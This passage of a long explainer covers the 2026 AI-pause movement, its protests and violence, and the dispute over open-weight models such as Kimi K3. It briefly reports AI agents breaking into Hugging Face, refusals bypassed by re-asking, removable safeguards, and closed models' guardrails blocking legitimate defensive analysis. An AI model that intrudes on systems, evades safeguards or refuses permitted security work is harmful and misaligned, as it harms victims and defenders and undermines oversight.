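| Irreplaceable | A freeze on AI development | Walkouts, petitions |

Irreplaceable is the newest of these groups, and the closest to left-wing populism. Climate activists, along with leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions, launched it in August 2026, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Its 18 partners for a walkout that October included the union National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement. The building trades unions, by contrast, support data centres.

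Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause and warning that lawmakers would step in if they didn't. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place.

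*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in a way that may cause trouble. The definition covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. The word "match" sets the bar at AGI, and "tasks" lowers it further. Models already on sale do as well as most people at a very broad range of tasks, so a court could read the bill as outlawing them. The signers of the October 2025 statement asked for much less.

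### The letter from inside the labs

The lab employees who published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026 asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems. The signers believe their companies may be close to this, and see a real risk that progress would then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They write that the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet.

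The technical tools would let each side check what the others are training. MIRI, for instance, has studied whether an inspector could repeat part of a lab's computation and get exactly the same numbers, which would make it hard to lie about what a data centre had been doing. The governance tools would include the agreements and a way to enforce them.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A first-day copy of the list, published by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. All but 18 of the 1,134 worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. The total later passed 1,300.

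The computer scientist Andrew Trask divided that evening's signatures by each company's headcount on LinkedIn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Employer | Share who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

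These shares are rough. The Google signers include people from Google Cloud and other divisions, so the true share at DeepMind is probably below 1.9%. But the count was taken on the day of publication, when many staff may not have seen the letter. The other 96% are not necessarily opponents. Senior people, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed at a much higher rate. Mowshowitz noticed that hardly anyone from Elon Musk's xAI signed.

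Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic had already called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June. OpenAI was more guarded, saying it expects that the world may need to pace development "at some point in the future". Meta's position was less clear. On the day its chief scientist signed the letter, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

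The signers don't agree with one another either. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed but promised to fight to "ensure we don't pause forever". Dean Ball, who objected to compulsory federal testing when he was a think-tank analyst and now works for OpenAI, also signed. He doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

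### Too soft, or too convenient?

MIRI's president, Nate Soares, reviewed the letter clause by clause and called it "decent by the standards of 2024". The signers begin by saying that a dramatically better future is "not guaranteed". Soares reads this as a polite way of saying that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He says that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately.

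Soares also objects that "security measures" and "oversight", two of the things the signers want time for, would be useless against AI that was rapidly improving itself, and that listing them makes the danger sound like an ordinary engineering problem. Readers could likewise take "emerging risks" to mean either models that break out of a test environment or the end of humanity. He would have written that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

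Mowshowitz prefers that sentence but defends the letter. He argues that it was deliberately vague so that people who disagree about extinction could still agree to prepare, and that the word "stop" would have lost many signers. He seems right about the signers, but whether the vagueness was worthwhile depends on what their signatures achieve. One commenter on his post doubted they would achieve much, because employees' letters work by putting pressure on management and this one targets a government that dislikes international bodies. Another, who sometimes advises policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful to officials who want to act and need political cover.

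Other critics think the letter suits the labs too well, and The Next Web reports the familiar suspicion of regulatory capture. Nobody can yet check that suspicion because the letter doesn't specify a mechanism. A cap on the most capable models would hold back the signers' own employers first and let others catch up, while a licence that only a few companies could obtain would protect those employers. Critics can also point to Sam Altman, who told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

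The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky had a simpler complaint about the bosses who signed: "It is their company. They could just stop." The usual reply is that labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing even though all would be better off if none did. Suppose, for illustration, that two labs each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each lab should then race whatever the other does. Inspections alone wouldn't change that, and an agreement would need a penalty of more than 1 point for cheating.

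But if racing alone earns only 2, perhaps because a lab is afraid of its own models, each lab would willingly slow down once it was sure the other had, so inspections would be enough. Executives who say they want to slow down are in effect claiming to be in this second situation, and they could make the claim more believable by stopping briefly on their own. OpenAI has stopped at least once, when, according to Altman, the Hugging Face break-in forced it to pause model training. A lab can evidently manage a short stop, though that doesn't show it could stop for a year.

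The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The letter's defenders answer that this is why it calls for an international effort. Ball thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, but neither he nor the letter's defenders have shown that China would sign one.

### Stop now, or get ready to stop?

The case for preparing first is that, without verification, a halt would bind only honest developers. If the US government ordered one tomorrow, it would have no reliable way to know whether labs abroad had stopped. Timing also matters. Mowshowitz quotes one person who used to think slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, would have changed nothing. That person now thinks an extra six months "might decide how this goes", because AI agents have made the best safety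 researchers much faster. By that logic, a movement that can win only one pause should save it until researchers can make the most of it.

People who want to stop now reply that nobody will recognise the last safe moment to do so. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the letter, writes that many experts think an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself at an accelerating rate) is plausible within two years. If governments need three years to negotiate and build an inspection system, preparing without slowing down would be the same as doing nothing. Models that speed up safety research also speed up the race. OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company.

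The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long the tools will take and how much warning there will be. Preparing and waiting is sensible for someone who expects self-improving AI in 2040, but not for someone who expects it in 2028.

Mowshowitz takes a position in between. Before the break-in he opposed forcing the labs to slow down, but he wanted the law to bar any lab that failed safety requirements from frontier training until it met them. He now thinks OpenAI may need to halt and fix its models. The main legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI also want more than preparation. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the labs to set up a joint pacing framework immediately, without waiting for Washington. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that month that "we must slow the pace", which goes well beyond what he had signed in July.

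### Inside the labs or outside them?

Campaigners who cooperate with the labs can point to the attention that lab employees' names brought. These employees know what the next models can do, and they can refuse to build them. Mowshowitz urges them to organise soon because he expects them to lose this leverage over time, presumably as AI takes over more of their work.

The drawback is that the companies get a say in the message, since OpenAI would probably not have endorsed a letter that told it to stop. At least one signer soon gave up on persuading from within. Jacob Coxon signed as an Anthropic employee in July and had resigned by 8 September. In a post that appears in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". The Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement the labs' leaders signed, organised a statement against Anthropic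 in November 2026.

The two approaches depend on each other more than either side tends to admit. Irreplaceable's walkout page mostly quotes lab employees, including an Anthropic team leader who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. If insiders had kept quiet, the protesters would have had a much weaker case. The insiders, in turn, need elected politicians to act on their demands, and large protests tend to get politicians' attention.

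### Should the movement join the fight over data centres?

In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres, which they presented as a way "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). According to a forum post, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, the bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a law to stop companies releasing harmful products. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without safety laws of their own, so that companies couldn't just build elsewhere.

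Local opposition to data centres appeals to people worried that AI could cause human extinction. Frontier training needs enormous data centres, and a town can refuse one without understanding AI alignment. The opponents also already have many supporters and local organisations, which the safety movement mostly lacks.

The alliance could also break up quickly, because many opponents of data centres care about water, noise or electricity bills, and a developer can offer better terms on all three without making any model safer. American voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey were much more willing to accept a local data centre that came with safeguards. A moratorium would also delay computing for hospitals and ordinary chatbots along with frontier training.

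There is a political drawback as well. Most of Irreplaceable's partners are progressive groups, and one is called Schools Drop ICE, a reference to the immigration enforcement agency. More than half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, but few are likely to march alongside such groups. Mowshowitz says opponents of the July letter have already tried to discredit it by linking it to the data-centre protests.

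### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

AI ethics researchers disagree most with the rest of the movement. They often support strict rules, but many think that warnings about extinction help AI companies. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued this and told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was doing harm today. An essay in Undark asks why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the calls to focus on a hypothetical danger. One answer it suggests is that focusing on this danger costs them far less than fixing the harm they already cause.

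Some of these critics also think that safety campaigners and accelerationists, despite their disagreements, share an odd worldview. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping beliefs that runs from transhumanism to effective altruism. Maréchal uses their work to argue that technology billionaires want a world in which other people are superfluous.

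*Big bang, low bar*, a reply opposing the *Nature* editorial, argues that the bar for taking a risk seriously should be low when the possible harm is large enough. The origin of the idea of AI catastrophe doesn't settle whether one could happen, and a company can exploit a real danger.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, about either catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style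 of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the testing of many hypotheses.

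| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
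| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen, but only one of the seven did, in Study 2. That result narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so it deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. But Study 3, which was larger, didn't reproduce it. Study 3's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval for the change of about −0.2 to +0.4 points on a ten-point scale, so any fall was very small. Participants in every group also thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

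*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, overstates the experiments when it cites them as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes and Gilardi measured what volunteers thought right after reading five headlines. The critics worry at least as much about newspapers, research funders and governments, which have limited pages, money and staff. An official who spends the year on bioweapons tests can't spend it on biased hiring software, whatever the public thinks. The experiments do suggest that campaigners can mention both kinds of danger without making their audience less concerned about either. Irreplaceable already does this, warning of climate damage and lost jobs alongside human extinction.

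### Marches, hunger strikes and a padlock

Most of the movement's activity is legal and fairly small. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November 2026, which the group described as its largest so far. Two weeks later, hundreds marched through London behind giant heads of Musk and Zuckerberg in a protest organised by the climate group Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK. Irreplaceable's walkout on 20 October reached 50 American cities and campuses, but only about two dozen people turned up outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco.

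Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the nuclear freeze movement, which brought a million people to New York's Central Park in 1982, though its own campaign is still far from that scale. *PauseAI* (2026), an article in the German newspaper Walsroder Zeitung, profiles an activist who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics for the cause, and asks why so few of the people who worry about AI protest. The most likely reason is that AI ranks low among the issues they care about.

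A few activists have taken more drastic action. In 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded that Amodei meet him. He ended the strike after 30 days without a response because his "body was beginning to shut down", he told Gazetteer SF (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*).

Stop AI had been blocking OpenAI's entrances since September 2024. On 22 February 2025, its members chained and padlocked the front door and sat down in front of it. Police offered to let them continue a few feet away on the public pavement, but they refused, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. One of the protesters was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retirement-age engineer and teacher. Her lawyer planned a necessity defence,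 which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Stop AI had announced the same defence for an earlier trial, on the grounds that OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone".

Such a defence usually fails unless the harm is imminent and the defendant had no legal alternative. In this case, the police had just offered a legal alternative. The jury convicted Kaufmyn on four counts. In August 2026, aged 69, she reported to jail for a 14-day sentence, reduced to about a week by time served, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). The headline needs qualifying because Reichstadter had already been in the county jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

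### Violence, and how the groups responded

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Stop AI's other co-founder was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026, Goldman reports.

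On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, allegedly went on to OpenAI's headquarters, attacked the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. In one he wrote that it was "time to actually act", but PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence. On Stop AI's forum he had asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group said it told him yes and he stopped posting.

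Stop AI announced that it had removed both its founders in 2025. PauseAI US says it vets volunteers and forbids all lawbreaking.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, blames their rhetoric. She argues that if prominent people keep telling anxious young followers that extinction is close, nobody should be surprised when one of those followers does something extreme. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against lumping campaigners for regulation together with people who want to destroy technology by force. He notes that the Luddites, English textile workers of the early 19th century, turned to violence after their complaints were ignored.

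Both could be right, since frightening predictions may push a few unstable people towards violence and legal protest may draw others away from it. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, says her group gives people "something other than violence to do". Two cases are far too few to show which effect is larger. Weiss-Blatt's argument also doesn't show whether the predictions are true, and people who believe them can hardly be expected to keep quiet.

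### Do radical tactics help or hurt?

The best evidence comes from other movements. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff had Americans read about or watch protests of varying severity. Extreme actions such as blocking a highway lowered support for the movement, because people found them immoral and identified less with the protesters. The same actions also attract the most publicity, which creates the dilemma.

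A radical group can still help a moderate one. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found in experiments with 2,772 people that radical tactics by one group in the animal rights or climate movement increased support for a moderate group in the same movement, which seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when they surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, although this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

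Violence by protesters looks more damaging. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that nonviolent protests increased the Democratic vote in nearby counties, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans in 1968 by an estimated 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points. Race shaped those reactions, so the figures won't apply to protests about AI.

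Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look moderate, but only to people who can distinguish the two groups. Their names are nearly the same, and they had some of the same early activists. After the attack on Altman's home, both groups had to answer for a man who wasn't a member of either.

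## Why do people disagree about releasing model weights?

A developer can't recall published weights. While a model is closed, its developer can watch for misuse, ban users, filter dangerous requests and fix safeguards that people have bypassed. None of this works on a copy running on someone else's computer. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, remains in published weights, but anyone who has them can often remove it with further training.

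Releasing a model's weights gives users much of the control that the developer loses. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the benefits: people can run the model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, pay only for the computing, and rely on a version that nobody else can change or retire. Some safety research, including work by the institute's own staff, also needs the weights.

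Most people on both sides accept these facts. They disagree about how dangerous the best models are, whether attackers or defenders gain more from having them, and whether limiting releases in one country would achieve anything.

### Open weights are not open source

Politicians and executives often use "open-source" and "open-weight" as if they meant the same thing. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes a spectrum of openness. The developer of an open-source model publishes the weights, the training code and information about the training data, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes only the weights. Few leading models are truly open-source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information on training data that the usual definition of open source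 requires.

Licences can also restrict what people do with published weights. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source system. Kimi K3, the Chinese model behind the dispute of July 2026, doesn't meet this standard. Companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million a year need a separate agreement before they can use it commercially (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

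Outsiders can test how an open-weight model behaves but can't check what went into it, which limits how far they can trust it. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that such models might "phone home" with users' data. Running the model offline would prevent that, but it wouldn't reveal a bias or hidden weakness that the developer had trained into it.

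Open-source software is often secure because programmers can read the code, find mistakes and fix them. Nobody can read a model's trillions of weights that way, which weakens the popular analogy between releasing weights and releasing source code. Researchers can still learn more from the weights than from a chat window.

### From Mozilla's statement to SB 1047

On 31 October 2023, the day before a British summit on AI safety, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on safety and openness. The signers, who included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, were responding to a growing view in governments that only a few companies should hold the most powerful models. They accepted that people could misuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones. They also argued that public access and scrutiny make a technology safer.

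In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a report on open weights that President Biden had ordered. It judged open weights by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, so it advised the government not to restrict open weights but to keep measuring the risks and be ready to act.

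California came closer to acting with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

The shutdown duty alarmed supporters of open weights, because no developer can shut down a copy that someone has downloaded. Wiener amended the bill so that the duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. He also made anyone who spent $10 million or more on further training responsible for the result. Opponents still feared that the threat of lawsuits would stop companies from publishing weights. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes,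 then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. SB 53, which California passed a year later, sets no shutdown duty.

### Kimi K3 and the letters of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, unveiled Kimi K3. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters, and Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable level territory* (2026) called it the largest open-weight language model available. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known leaderboard that ranks models on building web pages, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In Moonshot's own tests, it scored below Fable 5 overall but above OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

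Demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after three days. Limited computing capacity helps explain why the company would give away its best product. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told Scientific American that US export controls have left Chinese labs short of chips, and that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their hardware. Moonshot can still sell its own service, and it gains influence as others adopt K3.

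By 20 July the Trump administration was weighing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The options included trade blacklists, security warnings and an executive order, according to Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* adds a ban on government use, an emergency declaration that would restrict commercial transactions, and informal pressure through hostile congressional hearings.

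American companies objected within days. On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies wrote that losing access to these models would be a "tax on intelligence", the Atlantic Council reports. The next day OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he did not support a ban (Fortune, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* came out on 24 July 2026 with 25 signatories, including Nvidia and Meta. Talk of banning Chinese models prompted the letter, though it doesn't mention China. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and give customers control over their data. They concede that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but want rules to address demonstrated harms and avoid "premature restrictions". They also ask for more computing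 power for start-ups and researchers.

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the weekend, which left Anthropic as the most prominent company that hadn't signed. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the White House on AI, wrote that Anthropic "won't stop until they kneecap open source".

On Monday 27 July, Moonshot released K3's weights, as it had promised. The same day, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that want regulators to treat open models as defensive assets. Dario Amodei also replied to the critics that day in a post on Anthropic's website.

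Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban" on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do little for security, he argued, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government could train its model in secret and never publish it. He asked for three other measures:

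- tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- action against large-scale distillation
- compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

Amodei's denial is accurate, but compulsory tests could still keep some weights private. A tester can count a closed model's filters as protection. For an open-weight model, a sensible tester has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards and train it further. A closed model could therefore pass a test that an equally capable open-weight model fails. Amodei says testing should determine whether open models are riskier, so he may accept that result. A supporter of open weights could reasonably call the result a ban on publishing the most capable models.

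### No ban by December

The administration did not impose a general ban. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the administration had not put the Chinese labs on the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist, and had no comprehensive policy on distillation. It was relying on narrower steps, such as bans on government purchases, while American labs strengthened their own technical defences.

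Much of the autumn's debate was about how to design a workable rule. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls still work at the right chokepoints, but not on weights that are already public. The US Constitution may also limit Congress's power to regulate weights before they are published. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour, which would shield companies from liability if they meet set conditions.

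The industry is still lobbying. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Do open weights help defenders?

Supporters of openness got their best example from the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face that July. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Fable, two leading closed models, but their guardrails blocked much of the work because they treated studying an exploit "the same as launching one". It then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions.

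The usual reply is that developers could loosen their guardrails for trusted defenders. Anthropic already gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models through Project Glasswing. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also favours tiered access. But it notes that models still refuse requests from testers who have written permission to attack a client's system, and that open weights are currently the only reliable way to do that work. Vetting would have helped Hugging Face only if the company had completed it before the attack.

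The attackers in the incident were closed models, so keeping weights private doesn't prevent every disaster. Some supporters of releasing weights conclude that closed models are no safer than open ones, but the incident gives little evidence of what would happen if everyone could download models that capable.

The argument that releasing weights helps outsiders examine models also has some support. AISI waited for K3's weights before testing it on the same basis as other models, and the Open Source Initiative argues that a ban would make Chinese models harder for American researchers to examine. But if someone finds a flaw in an open-weight model, people who prefer the flawed version can keep it even after the developer publishes a better one.

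Independence from the provider is probably the most convincing benefit of open weights for ordinary businesses. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't practically check nationality across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. Customers with a downloaded model could have kept using it. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the order as proof that nobody could rely on American models.

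Full independence is expensive, however. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the weights would take 20 of them. Most users will rent K3 from a hosting company instead. Seven were offering it on the day of release, and most charged the same as Moonshot. These customers still have the advantage of being able to change supplier, but they don't control the machines it runs on.

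Some open models are much cheaper than their closed equivalents. At advertised prices, one long run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Such savings matter to start-ups, and nearly half of the founders who answered a survey in Y Combinator's network said they used open-weight models in their products. The low prices also help attackers.

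### Will attackers move faster than defenders?

Opponents of releasing the weights of the most capable models begin with the fact that a release can't be undone. If a model turns out to be dangerous six months later, no regulator can recall it. Someone who is unsure about the danger therefore has a reason to wait, and that reason gets stronger as models become more capable.

The best evidence of misuse risk is about hacking. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3 together, and The Decoder reports the results in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

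| Test | Leading US closed models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for exploiting 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws exploited to gain full control of the target | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed the whole attack on a simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone has given it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be harder to break into.

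These results weaken the Open Source Initiative's claim that research has found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse. In AISI's earlier tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals just by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation of GLM-5.2 that had similar results. But the government testers switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the table doesn't show how much those safeguards protect the public.

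The results also support the other side's main reply, that open models lag behind closed ones. AISI put the lag in cyber capability at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before an equivalent model is free to download.

Whether a few months is enough depends on the defender. A large software company can patch a flaw in days, but a small hospital may run the same unpatched system for years. The lag between closed and open models could also change. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would have matched them between August and November. AISI warned against such a forecast, and K3 was still well behind in the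 summer tests.

Amodei worries more about biology, where he thinks attackers may have a lasting advantage. A capable enough model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and distribute. He presents this as a possibility to be tested. His argument is stronger support for testing models before release than for assuming that every capable model is dangerous.

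Mishcon de Reya objects that keeping weights closed only delays attackers. States can train their own models or steal someone else's, so restrictions mostly stop less capable attackers. The objection is fair if the main threat is a foreign army, but it's weak for bioweapons, because less capable attackers couldn't build them without help and a few years' delay could matter a lot.

The most practical objection to American limits is that the best open-weight models are Chinese. If Congress stopped American labs from publishing weights, Moonshot's K3 would remain available, and the next version would probably be released too. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate out of self-interest on preventing AI-enabled biological weapons. Chinese policy could also change. The day after Moonshot unveiled K3, President Xi Jinping urged delegates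 at an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but he also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

Part of the July dispute was about how K3 became so good. In distillation, a lab sends a very large number of prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This takes much less computing than learning the same skills from scratch, which is why Amodei says it lets Chinese labs partly evade chip controls.

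The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3 and of having access to export-controlled Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions. The dates leave little time for distillation, though they don't rule it out. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, switched it off three days later and kept it off for several weeks, and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July. Moonshot would have had to collect Fable's outputs in those three days or soon after Fable's return.

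The Decoder sees support for the charge in K3's test scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Fable's answers would be good at general coding and worse at hacking, as K3 is. But the scores are weak evidence, because a lab that spent less effort on hacking skills would get the same pattern.

The companies disagree about distillation less than their rhetoric suggests. The signers of the July letter call it a widely used technique and ask for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying, a request Amodei quoted with approval. He thinks large distillation operations are a national security problem because an authoritarian state backs the companies running them, while the signers worry more that a broad rule would restrict ordinary research.

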